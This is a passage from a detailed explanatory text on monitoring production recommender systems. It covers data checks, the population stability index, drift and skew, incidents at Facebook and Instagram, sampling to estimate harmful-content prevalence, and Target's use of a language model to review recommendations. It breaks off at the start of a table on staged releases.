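Counting the training examples is the simplest check, and it finds faults that more elaborate checks miss. For example, a streaming service might normally collect 200 million examples a night, but only 150 million when the logs from one region fail to arrive. Training would still finish, and the model would still score well on held-out data, because the held-out examples come from the same incomplete log. A count that is too high can also indicate a fault. In *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, a 2020 checklist, Yan warns that duplicate customer or product IDs can multiply the rows when a program joins two tables.

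Data can have the right number of rows and still contain wrong values. Yan suggests checking each feature's share of blanks, minimum and maximum, set of categories and date format, since someone may have switched the order of day and month. In a Google paper, *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that errors in the input data can cancel any gain from a better algorithm.

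Engineers then test the model on examples that they kept out of training. Yan holds back at least the latest seven days of data and checks whether the model ranks products better than a simple list sorted by yesterday's sales. If the model fails, the pipeline should stop, because keeping a stale model in use is better than releasing a faulty one. If it passes, Yan retrains it on all the data, including the held-back days, so that the released version learns from the most recent data. That version isn't the one that passed the test, and because of churn it would be prudent to check it too.

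Comparing the new model with the last one can reveal faults that don't show up in an average score. Yan says that something is probably wrong if a product jumps from 10,000th in the old ranking to first in the new one. The alarm threshold has to be higher than the normal variation between training runs, which an operator can measure by training twice on the same data. No change at all is also suspicious, because the job may have republished yesterday's model.

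An alarm that stops publication needs a much lower false alarm rate than a chart that someone just looks at. If a model has 300 features and each feature's check raises a false alarm on 1% of days, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming the alarms are independent. The system would then publish on only about one day in 20. For it to block a sound model only once in 100 days, each check could raise a false alarm on only about 0.003% of days. Operators therefore have to limit blocking to large changes or a few important features.

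### While the model serves

Some values are wrong in any model, such as a probability above 1, a negative age, or a result that is not a number. Software can check for these on every request, but these checks catch a fault only when it produces an impossible value. If a supplier starts sending account ages in milliseconds instead of seconds, an account opened 30 days ago appears to be 82 years old, which a range check would catch. The same mistake in visit lengths turns a ten-second visit into one of 2.8 hours, which a range check might miss because it is unusual but possible.

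A check on permitted categories would have caught a fault at Google in 2009. *Instrumentation, Observability & Monitoring of Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 talk by Wills, a Slack engineer who had worked at Google, describes how the search team replaced two-letter language codes such as "en" with longer ones such as "en_us" without telling the advertising team. The new codes were not in the advertising model's training data, so all its language features became useless at once. No check before publication could have prevented the fault, because the model was already serving.

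Staleness checks raise an alarm when the model in use is too old, for example more than two days old in a service that retrains its model daily. This catches a training job that has stopped, or a publication check that keeps rejecting new models without anyone noticing. McGlohon's 2021 Google talk, *Demystifying ML in Production*, lists backlogs in the training pipeline among the main risks to manage. To set the age limit, Wills recommends training one model on data from six months ago and another on data from a month ago, then testing both on today's data.

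Monitoring needs a separate check on the age of the inputs. If the store that holds each user's recent viewing stops updating, it keeps supplying yesterday's values. These values are within the valid range and their distribution matches yesterday's exactly, so neither a range check nor a drift measure would detect the fault.

Operators can also watch the distribution of the model's scores, which is available immediately, whereas clicks take time to accumulate. If the average predicted chance of a click falls from 4% to 2.5% overnight, either the users have changed or something is wrong with the inputs or the model. Each new model shifts the scores a little, so staff have to compare scores from the same model. At Slack, according to Wills, the server attached the model's build number to every measurement and log entry so that engineers could trace a problem to a particular model.

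Slack's search service also checked its learned ranking against that of BM25, an old, simple formula that ranks documents by how well their words match the query. A large difference was a warning that something had gone badly wrong. A recommender's output could be compared with a list of the most popular items in the same way, but personalisation is supposed to make the two differ, so a sudden change in the difference would be more informative than its size.

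### The population stability index

An alarm on a distribution needs a number that expresses how far the distribution has moved. Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit model, and monitoring tools for other kinds of model have adopted it. The analyst sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin then and now:

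PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When a share rises, both factors are positive, and when it falls, both are negative, so every change adds to the total and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. If the missing values of a feature rise from 2% to 10%, the calculation is:

| Bin | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Contribution |
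|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.08 | 1.609 | 0.129 |
| Present | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.08 | −0.085 | 0.007 |

The index is 0.136. It would be the same if the analyst split the present values into many bins, as long as all the bins shrank by the same proportion.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and the usual thresholds to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 calls for no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model. The rise in missing values would therefore call for investigation, and the missing share would have to reach about 14% to pass the upper threshold. These thresholds are a convention, and Potgieter and colleagues point out that Lewis did not connect them to a defined size of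 shift or to chance variation. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, also objects that banks use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million data sets for each of several sample sizes and counted how often the index reached 0.25. With ten bins of equal size, the results were:

| Number of cases | Alarms when nothing had changed | Alarms when the true index was 0.10 |
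|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

When nothing has changed, the average index is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of cases. With ten bins and 50 cases, this is 0.18, so a bank with a small portfolio gets alarms from chance alone. With a million requests, a modest hourly volume for a large recommender, it is 0.000009. A standard significance test would then report a change at an index of about 0.00002, roughly one six-thousandth of Lewis's lower threshold, so almost any real shift would count as significant.

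With 500 cases, the index measures a moderate shift fairly accurately, and alarms are rare because the shift is 0.10 and the alarm threshold is 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues consider this rarity a failure to detect the shift. But whether a shift of 0.10 matters depends on how much it harms the ranking, which the index does not measure.

In their alternative, staff explicitly state the largest change they would tolerate in any category's share, such as five percentage points, and the method tests whether the real change exceeds it. The tolerance can't be larger than the smallest old share, so for the feature in the example, with 2% missing, it could be two points at most. The method comes from banking, and its designers tested it on simulated and real data, but not on recommenders.

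The choice of measure also affects which faults staff notice. Weichbrodt (2023), in *Symptom-based alerting for machine learning*, mentions a simpler distance, taken from the paper by Zinkevich and colleagues, that adds up the differences between the two distributions. Applied to bins, with every difference counted as positive, it compares with the index as follows:

| Change in one category | PSI | Sum of differences |
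|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 10% | 0.136 | 0.16 |
| From 50% to 58% | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| From 10% to 0% | 0.011 | 0.20 |

An eight-point change in a rare category moves the index more than five times as much as the same change in a common one, which makes the index well suited to monitoring missing values. However, the index can miss a category that disappears, as the last row shows. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the formula that Potgieter and colleagues give leaves out any bin that has become empty. If tablets supply 10% of requests and then disappear from the data, the index hardly moves. An analyst can avoid this by giving every bin a small minimum share. With a minimum of 0.01%, the index would be about 0.70, but the result depends heavily on the minimum chosen.

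Averages over all users can hide a local fault. If a country with 3% of the traffic loses all values for a feature, the share of missing values across all countries rises from 2% to about 5%, and the index is only 0.03. Wills says Slack kept separate measurements for its largest customers because one customer's experience would otherwise be hidden by noise.

### Drift, corrupted data and training-serving skew

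A high index shows that the data have changed, but staff still have to find out why. The cause may be drift, which means the data are accurate but the world has changed, as when warm weather led the yarn shop's customers to look for lighter yarn. The data may instead be corrupted, so that the values no longer mean what they did when the model was trained, even if the world is the same. The difference matters because retraining on fresh data can adapt the model to new tastes, whereas retraining on corrupted data builds the fault into it.

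A sudden change in one feature on the day another team released new software suggests corruption, while a slow change in several related features suggests drift. Neither sign is reliable, because a news event can change what people want within an hour and corruption can be gradual. Weichbrodt, who has worked on recommenders at the fashion retailer Zalando, describes one of her own silent failures, in which a field used for filtering gradually went from 80% full to 20%. Impossible values are stronger evidence of corruption, since no change in taste produces them.

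People may start to respond differently to the same films, which changes the relation between features and clicks even though every feature keeps its old distribution. Engineers call this concept drift. No measure of the features can detect it, so staff need data on outcomes, such as clicks.

A model can also receive wrong inputs from its first day in use. Training-serving skew is a difference between the feature values in the training data and those the live model receives. It often arises because two programs calculate the same feature. Slack faced this risk because its live system ran in the programming language PHP and its training pipeline in Java. According to Wills, Slack's first solution was to calculate every feature in PHP, log the results and train on those. Yan describes a case in which another process fills in missing customer details for daily reports, so the model is trained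 on more complete records than it receives in use.

Checks on held-out data can all miss skew between training and serving. For example, a feature might count the comedies a subscriber watched in the last 30 days. If the training program calculates it at midnight, the count includes the comedy the subscriber chose that evening, which is the choice the model is meant to predict. The model appears excellent in training and on the held-out examples, because the same program prepared both. In serving, the subscriber has not yet chosen, so the model loses this advantage.

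Engineers can find this fault by recording the features at the moment of each request and comparing them with the values that the training program calculates for the same request. Wills recommends a lighter check, in which the same counters run in training and in service so that staff can compare the distributions. Yan and Weichbrodt suggest training on the recorded features themselves, as Slack did, which removes the second calculation. However, a new feature has no recorded history, so the team must collect it for some time before a model can learn from it. Training on recorded features also doesn't protect against corruption, because if a live feature is wrong, the record is wrong in the same way and the two sets of values agree.

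### Drifter, a monitor for features

Outbrain, which recommends articles and adverts on publishers' websites, built a system to monitor individual features as data arrive. In *Drifter*, Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues (2023) explain that the company's click models can have hundreds of features and may update every few minutes, so bad data do harm quickly. For each feature, Drifter measures coverage (the share of examples with a value) and cardinality (the number of distinct values). It also ranks features by how much information each gives about the outcome, such as a click.

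A fall in coverage suggests missing data, and a jump in cardinality may mean that someone has changed a format. A feature that has turned into noise drops in the ranking even if its coverage is unchanged. Drifter sends these figures to Prometheus, a widely used program for storing measurements, and teams write their own alarms. The basic alarms go off when a figure has changed by more than a set threshold since an earlier time. Škrlj and colleagues found these simple comparisons sufficient in practice.

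Another, much less sensitive alarm goes off when the standard deviation of a figure exceeds half its average. If the alarm covers 24 hours of readings and the feature's coverage is otherwise steady, the feature has to be missing entirely for more than a fifth of that time, nearly five hours, to set it off. A fall in coverage from 98% to 90% would never trigger it.

Each team runs its own copy of Drifter, which needs less than one gigabyte of memory and two processor threads. Drifter keeps these requirements low by estimating the number of distinct values instead of counting them exactly, and by limiting how many combinations of features it examines in each batch. The paper is inconsistent about Drifter's scale, giving millions of examples per minute in the abstract but up to millions per ten minutes in the body. The abstract's figure of up to a billion predictions per second describes the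 recommendation system whose data Drifter monitors, not Drifter itself.

The evidence that Drifter works consists mainly of one incident. An important feature, which several teams had helped to build, temporarily went missing. Drifter's charts showed the feature's coverage and ranking falling together, and the effect on model quality became visible slightly later. This is a plausible success, but Škrlj and colleagues, most of whom worked at Outbrain, report neither a false alarm rate nor a count of the faults Drifter missed. They compare Drifter with other products by the capabilities listed on websites and in documentation, without running them on the same data. The paper is good evidence that it is practical for a company to monitor every feature, but weak evidence about how much harm this prevents.

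Drifter could read raw data, but the engineers concluded that it had to apply the same processing as the prediction models to avoid skew. A monitor that reads the data before processing can't detect faults that the processing introduces.

### What the research on monitoring covers

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 formal publications and 36 other documents, such as company websites and tool manuals, from a search that ended in early 2025. These works most often describe monitoring model accuracy, data drift and anomalies. For data drift, the review's tables list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, in 19 works and the stability index in nine. The tools that appear most often are open source and include Prometheus and the charting program Grafana, both of which were part of Drifter.

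Measuring accuracy requires the true outcome, which often arrives late or never. Nearly half of the works propose methods that don't need outcomes. Some of these methods track the model's confidence, and others run a second model and look for disagreement, as Slack did with BM25.

There is far less evidence about whether monitoring helps in practice. Only 18 of the 136 works (13%) evaluate it in an industrial setting, a category that includes surveys of practitioners. Another 53% use laboratory experiments, simulations and similar academic tests, and 24% propose a solution without evaluating it. Most works name no field of application. Among the formally published ones, the most common field is machinery such as vehicles and robots, where a failure is easier to recognise than a poor film recommendation.

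Only one work in the review monitors business value and user engagement, the results a shop or streaming service cares about most. Naveed and colleagues suggest that researchers may find these measures too straightforward to write about, so the gap doesn't show that companies ignore them. They also excluded personal blogs, videos and presentations, the kind of source in which engineers such as Wills, Yan and Weichbrodt describe their work. They excluded large language models and other foundation models too, so the review barely covers the newest generative recommenders.

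### Alerts on inputs or on symptoms

Engineers disagree about which of these measurements should trigger an alert. Weichbrodt argues for alerting on symptoms, the effects that users feel, a principle she takes from ordinary software monitoring. She works backwards through the steps of a request, from the user's reaction to the rules applied to the model's output, the model itself and the incoming data. Her first priority is the model's accuracy in live use, together with whatever the people responsible for the product fear most. In a project that rejected loan applications, they most feared unfair rejections, and an alarm went off if fewer than 95% of the rejections were correct. Her next priority is the distribution of the responses, including the share that are empty. Input features come last and are used to help find the cause of a problem.

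Weichbrodt argues that an input can change without affecting the output, so the importance of the alarm is unclear. She quotes a data scientist at a large lender whose new monitoring tool produced several alarms a week about changed inputs. Most came from changes in the business or had no explanation, and the team acted on none of them. Yan warns that people who receive too many alarms start to ignore them. The lender is a single case, and its team might have acted if someone had been clearly responsible for the data, a question Weichbrodt raises herself. Still, Naveed and colleagues also observe that a shift in a distribution does not always affect the model's performance.

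The main objection is that symptoms appear late. Suppose a fault lowers the share of recommendations that people click from 5% to 4.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 740,000 recommendations from before the fault and as many from after it. A shop that shows 100,000 a day would wait more than a week, even if trade were otherwise steady. If the cause is a feature whose missing values have risen from 2% to 10%, checking that feature directly would reveal the fault within minutes, because 200 requests would contain about 20 missing values instead of 4.

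Weichbrodt accepts part of this. A food delivery service learns the true delivery time after about an hour, but a parcel service waits days, and a company that rejects a customer as a likely fraudster never learns whether it was right. Users of a recommender can't react to items it didn't show them. She therefore ranks the distribution of responses second. It is available immediately, and it reveals smaller changes than user reactions do because there is more data and less noise. She also makes one exception for inputs, and gives the comparison between training and serving data the highest priority.

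Staff may also notice a problem without being able to find its cause. Wills recalls that in 2008 Google's advertising system began to show fewer and fewer adverts. Staff noticed, blamed the financial crisis and adjusted the settings, which helped for about a day. The cause was a feedback loop among some 16 learning systems that supplied one another with inputs. By his account, it took about two months to find, including six weeks spent building basic monitoring for the individual systems. This is one engineer's recollection a decade later, but it illustrates why a company would record its systems' inputs even if it never sets alerts on them.

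The two positions conflict less when the consequences of a false alarm are considered. Before a model is published, a false alarm about an input usually means using a slightly older model for a day, and software can respond without waking anyone. While the model is serving, every alarm takes up somebody's attention, which is a reason to alert on symptoms and only a short list of inputs. A company can choose that list by measuring how much each feature contributes. According to Wills, Google did this by working out, for each model, how much worse its results would be without a given input. If losing a feature would noticeably damage the ranking, an alarm on its coverage is justified at any hour. Changes in the other features can go into a log for engineers to consult when a symptom appears.

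## Monitoring what users are shown

Accurate data and a working model can still produce a bad page. *Recommender systems*, an engineering post from the design software company Canva, gives the example of a row of templates that differ only in size. Each template suits the user, so the model does well on its metrics, but the user doesn't need a row of copies. Canva's engineers therefore look at both the metrics and sample recommendations laid out as users would see them.

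High engagement can hide worse problems. In a 2018 post quoted in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. If a fault put such posts into 2% of the positions in a feed, and each held attention 20% longer than the post it replaced, total viewing time would rise by 0.4%. Netflix gained about as much from 60 days of deliberate improvements, so a team watching only viewing time could mistake the fault for a success.

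### Reports, surveys and outside tests

User complaints are easy for the operator to collect, but they are incomplete. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest point out that people leave many harms unreported, especially when they sought out the content. Rare kinds of harm also produce too few reports to reveal a trend. Across Pinterest's policies, the number of confirmed reports correlated only weakly with how often people saw violating content.

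Surveys reach people who would never file a report. According to a court complaint cited by CBS News, an internal Meta survey from 2020 found that about 12% of Instagram users reported seeing graphic content. Such figures are percentages of users, so they can't be compared directly with the share of views that are harmful. If 0.1% of views are harmful and someone sees 700 posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one harmful post is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%, assuming that harmful posts are spread evenly. In practice a few users may receive most of them, and a survey can reveal this pattern, which is hidden in an average over all views. However, survey answers depend on memory and on what each person considers graphic.

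Journalists and researchers can test a service without the company's help. In 2025, CBS News searched for about 30 keywords on both Instagram and TikTok. It found 116 accounts posting violent material on Instagram, with 4.4 million followers in total, and 40 on TikTok, with 132,000. This test compares how easily people can find such accounts by searching, which may differ from how often each app recommends them. An outsider can also open a test account and record its feed, but cannot know how typical that feed is.

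### Estimating prevalence

To learn how often people see harmful content, an operator can draw a random sample of views and have reviewers label each one. The share of views that showed rule-breaking content is called prevalence. Meta counts views instead of posts because a post may reach a million people or nobody. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric. Few companies have published it. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) names only Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

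The difficulty is that harmful views are rare. In an invented service, 0.1% of views are harmful, and a fault raises this to 0.13%. Staff want an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. The number of views they must review in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prevalence before and after the fault, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives about 200,000 views in each period, which would include about 200 harmful views before the fault and 260 after it. The difference between two such counts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 21, so a gap of 60 would stand out most of the time. With 10,000 views in each period, reviewers would expect 10 harmful views before the fault and 13 after it, and would detect the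 rise only about one time in ten.

The requirement changes quickly with the size of the rise and the rarity of the harm. These figures are also invented:

| Prevalence before | Prevalence after | Views to review in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 24,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |
| 0.01% | 0.013% | 2 million |

Reviewing 200,000 views at 30 seconds each takes almost 1,700 hours. A team that reviews 2,000 a day needs 100 days to finish one period's sample, and the fault may have ended by then. Real changes can be this small. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025. By the same formula, detecting that rise with a simple random sample would take about 195,000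 views per quarter.

Operators can review fewer views by sampling more heavily where harm is likely, as Meta does for some kinds of violation. Suppose software flags 5% of the invented service's views as risky, and these contain 80% of the harmful ones. The flagged views are then 1.6% harmful and the others 0.021%. Reviewers take half their sample from each group, multiply each group's rate by its share of all views, and add the results: 0.05 × 1.6% + 0.95 × 0.021% = 0.1%. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average. Detecting the rise now takes about 92,000 views per period instead of 200,000. The reduction isn't larger because a fifth of the harmful views are scattered among the unflagged ones, where reviewers seldom find them.

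Pinterest uses weighted sampling to select items and a language model to label them. An item's chance of entering the daily sample depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small amount so that unscored items can still be selected. Dobi and colleagues report that the model labels items about 15 times faster and more than ten times more cheaply than human reviewers, with decisions of comparable quality. Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year. It alerts an engineer when the weekly change in prevalence exceeds the smallest change that the sample can reliably detect, a threshold that differs by policy. Outsiders can check the method but not the results, because Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential.

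### Labelling errors and changing definitions

When harm is rare, a small rate of false positives can distort the estimate badly. Dobi and colleagues give the relation:

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

Recall is the share of harmful views that the labeller recognises. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure, and most of the views labelled harmful are not. If true prevalence rises by 30%, measured prevalence rises by only 14%. Detecting that rise in a simple random sample takes about 440,000 views per period, more than twice as many as with perfect labels.

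An analyst who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true prevalence. A change in the error rates is harder to handle, because it looks like a change in what users see. Pinterest therefore treats an unexpected rise in measured prevalence as suspect. Staff rerun the labelling on the same sample and send experts the items that most affect the result.

The reported prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta also announced that its next figures would reflect its use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The following report, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), shows that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over two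 quarters. Meta attributes this to real-world events, but outsiders can't tell how much the new tools contributed.

Prevalence also depends on the company's content rules. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that when Meta relaxes its standards, posts that used to count as violations drop out of the figure although people still see them. A low prevalence therefore means that people rarely see what the company currently forbids. The figure excludes material that the company permits but intends to demote, the kind most affected by Facebook's best-known ranking failure.

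### Facebook's ranking failure, 2021–22

Most of what outsiders know about this failure comes from a leaked internal report that The Verge obtained. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in News Feed. The system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation, but it was distributing them widely instead. Views of these accounts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The Verge first implied that the figure applied to misinformation in general, then clarified, with confirmation from Facebook, that it referred to views of these accounts.

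The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. Intermittent faults are hard to trace because the symptom may disappear for unrelated reasons while someone is testing a possible cause. The internal investigation found that the system had also failed to demote posts that probably contained nudity or violence, as well as Russian state media, which Facebook had recently promised to stop recommending. Staff classed the failure as a level-one incident, one step below a global outage.

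According to the internal documents, the fault had existed since 2019 but had no noticeable effect before October 2021. Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, said only that the cause was a software bug. Neither he nor the press reports explained why it took effect after two years.

Osborne confirmed that the company had found inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary rises in its internal metrics. He denied any meaningful long-term effect and said the bug had not affected content that qualified for deletion. In a statement quoted in Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), the company said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. It argued that only a very small number of views were affected, because most posts are never eligible for demotion, and that its other protections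 had stayed in place.

According to the leaked report, up to half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk, which seems to contradict the company's reply. Both can be true if half of all requests passed through the faulty code but few of the posts shown were due for demotion. Suppose such posts normally account for 1% of views. A 30% rise takes them to 1.3%, which changes only 3 views in 1,000 but still amounts to 30 million a day in a feed with 10 billion daily views. These figures are invented, and the company didn't publish the real ones. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, noted that Osborne offered no data for his claim, and that the number of posts and additional views remained unknown.

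The 30% rise also gives a rough idea of how much the demotions normally reduced views. If they had halved an account's views, removing them completely would have doubled its views. A 30% rise implies either that the demotions usually cut views by less than a quarter or that the bug disabled them only some of the time.

Protocol doubted that anyone outside could check Meta's account. Meta had stopped giving new users access to CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track popular posts, and a rise in its quarterly prevalence figures could have reflected the war in Ukraine as easily as the bug. The press coverage adds little independent confirmation because it relies on The Verge's description of the same document. Meta itself confirmed that demotion failed repeatedly because of a bug, and only the size of the effect remains in dispute.

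Facebook's staff noticed the failure through a measure of what users were seeing, but they took about five months to find the cause. A more direct check would compare the final scores of posts due for demotion with the scores they should have. It could find such a fault before views changed, and it would point to the step that failed.

### Instagram's violent Reels, February 2025

On 25 and 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world reported that Reels, the app's short-video feed, had filled with videos of killings, accidents and other gore. A cyclist whose feed normally showed dogs and bikes let a journalist log in to his account. 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence* reports that most of the videos the journalist saw in about 15 minutes of scrolling were behind a "sensitive content" warning. Some users saw gore even though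 they had set Instagram's sensitive content control to its strictest level, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025).

Meta apologised on 27 February and said it had fixed an error that caused Reels to recommend videos it should not have. It did not explain the error, Duffy reported for CNN in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*. According to PetaPixel, Instagram also declined to reveal how many people the error had affected. The warnings suggest that Instagram had correctly identified many of the videos as graphic, and that a later step failed to keep them out of recommendations. Meta has not confirmed this explanation, but it has told CBS News that its policy is not to recommend violent content.

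The people who post such videos noticed the error too. Matthew Furman, a student who runs more than 40 gore pages, told CBS News that posts from months earlier suddenly went viral and he gained, by his own estimate, about 200,000 followers in a day. He had no inside knowledge of the system, but he believed Instagram had changed its algorithm and said it pushed his videos because they always had the highest engagement. If he is right about engagement, an alarm set to detect a fall in viewing time would not have gone off.

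Meta's prevalence figures were also poorly suited to detecting the surge. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described prevalence during that quarter as largely unchanged for most problem areas. If prevalence is normally 0.1% and triples for two days, the average over a 90-day quarter is 0.104%, a change that would disappear in rounding. The harm may also fall on a small group. If one user in 1,000 receives a feed that is half gore and everyone watches equally often, prevalence rises by only 0.05 percentage points on those days. Meta also says that for violent content its calculation counts views from before it added a warning cover, so it would presumably leave out views of videos that already had one. Most of what the journalist saw on the cyclist's account already had a cover.

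### Language models as relevance judges

Shops face a less dangerous version of the same problem when, for example, they recommend oven cleaner to someone looking at beer. Click data takes days to reveal such failures, and employees can review only a tiny share of the catalogue. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US retailer Target uses a language model as the first reviewer. The Model Sanity Service, or MOSS, runs every four hours and has monitored Target's recommendations for more than six months.

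Each run begins by sampling products in proportion to their traffic, with a minimum chance of selection so that rarely viewed products also appear. For each product, the system retrieves the recommendations shown beside it and gives their titles to o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The prompt also describes the purpose of the list. A substitute should do the same job as the original product, while a bundle should contain things that people buy together. The model scores each recommendation from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less triggers an alert.

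Given a second prompt, the model then classifies the failure, for example as the wrong category, a mismatch with the shopper's intent or bad product data, and suggests a next step. Employees review the alerts and decide what to do. Nesen and colleagues regard the scores as a way to prioritise this review rather than as final judgements.

To test the judge, two experts labelled 498 pairs of products without seeing any model's scores, and a third settled their disagreements. They considered 87 recommendations poor enough to deserve an alert. The main comparison is with Target's existing embeddings, lists of numbers that place products close together if customers' behaviour or the catalogue's categories connect them. These covered 421 of the pairs, and the deployed judge returned scores for 419 of those. The published rates correspond to the following counts:

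| | Deployed judge | Existing embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 85 | 107 |
| Correct alerts | 45 | 49 |
| False alarms | 40 | 58 |
| Poor recommendations missed | 32 | 28 |
| Precision (share of alerts that were correct) | 0.529 | 0.458 |
| AUC | 0.829 | 0.794 |

AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen poor recommendation below a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The language model's lead is small: its uncertainty range overlaps with the embeddings' range, and Nesen and colleagues do not claim that the difference is statistically significant. At the chosen thresholds, the language model raised fewer false alarms but missed more poor recommendations. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the comparison, so both sets of figures may be somewhat optimistic.

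Target could have deployed a more accurate version. With the original prompt, the same model had a precision of 0.574 and an AUC of 0.871, and it found 75% of the poor recommendations instead of 58%. The company changed the prompt because it wanted answers that software could read reliably and few enough alerts for its reviewers to handle. For substitutes, the new wording cut the share of poor recommendations that the judge found from 63% to 32%. GPT-5's AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.528 with the new prompt. A judge this sensitive to wording needs monitoring too, particularly as the supplier may change the model without notice. Target's system therefore compares each run with the previous seven days and warns staff if the average score falls by 1.5 points or the alert rate rises by 15 percentage points.

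Nearly half of the deployed judge's alerts on the benchmark were false, but some of these may be matters of opinion. The two experts agreed on 85.3% of the pairs. Because most recommendations are acceptable, the experts would have agreed on 71.1% by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which gives (85.3 − 71.1) / (100 − 71.1), or about 0.49. This counts as moderate agreement. The language model agreed with each expert about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Because the benchmark's answers are so uncertain, no judge can score much better than this on it.

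An alert's usefulness also depends on what reviewers count as a success. In a separate study, experts examined 116 alerts from the original prompt and considered 98 (84%) worth acting on, but only 65 (56%) met the benchmark's stricter definition. The experts reviewed items the system had already flagged, and they did so before Target adopted the new prompt, so the 84% figure is weak evidence about the alerts its staff receive now.

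In one typical production run, the judge scored 1,773 pairs and flagged 28.4% of them, about 500. If its error rates were the same as on the benchmark, the correction for labelling errors described earlier implies that 36% of the pairs were poor recommendations, twice the benchmark's share, and that about 130 of the 500 alerts were false. But the recommendations may be no worse than in the benchmark, and the judge may make more mistakes on rarely viewed products. To find out which explanation is right, Target would need people to label a random sample of the whole run, including pairs the judge did not flag.

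The strongest evidence for the system is that it helped find two defects. In one case, alerts were concentrated among rarely viewed products in a few categories. Engineers traced them to a statistical error in a step that recommends products based on many customers' behaviour, and fixed it. The affected products had so little traffic that the fault could easily have gone unnoticed in overall clicks and sales.

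The other defect was in a list of bundles. For a children's board book, the judge gave high scores to books from the same series but 1 out of 10 to an adult horror paperback and an adult romance novel. The low-scoring items all came from a secondary source that filled the list when the main source ran out. Target tested a newer set of algorithms on 99 products, and the alert rate fell from 41.6% to 9.8%.

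That percentage probably overstates the improvement for shoppers. For the 99 products, the old algorithms returned 995 recommendations and the new ones 348, which, at the reported rates, means about 380 fewer flagged items but also about 270 fewer acceptable ones. Nesen and colleagues say the shorter lists are intentional. However, the improvement was measured with the same judge that detected the problem, and the company has not yet tested the effect on customers in a controlled experiment.

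Everyone who wrote the paper works for Target, which built the system, chose the benchmark and selected the incidents to describe. The paper reports many of the weaknesses, including the poorer results of the deployed prompt, but leaves false alarm rates over time and the delay before detection to future work. Two confirmed defects in six months show that the method can find faults that click data would probably miss. Without a count of missed faults or of staff hours spent on false alarms, nobody can judge whether the method is worthwhile. It also scores each recommendation separately and without customer data, so it can't measure whether a list suits a particular person, and a list of ten almost identical lamps could receive full marks.

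## Releasing a new model and rolling it back

Monitoring finds faults in a model people are already using. Operators can limit the damage by releasing each new model in stages, so that few people see its choices before staff know it works. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, and ten described releasing models in stages. The engineers worked on products from chatbots to driverless cars, so their accounts cover general practice rather than recommenders in particular.

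### From offline tests to full release

Companies use different names and numbers of stages, but a full sequence for a recommender would look like this:

| Stage | Who sees the new model's choices | What it can reveal | Who or what can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
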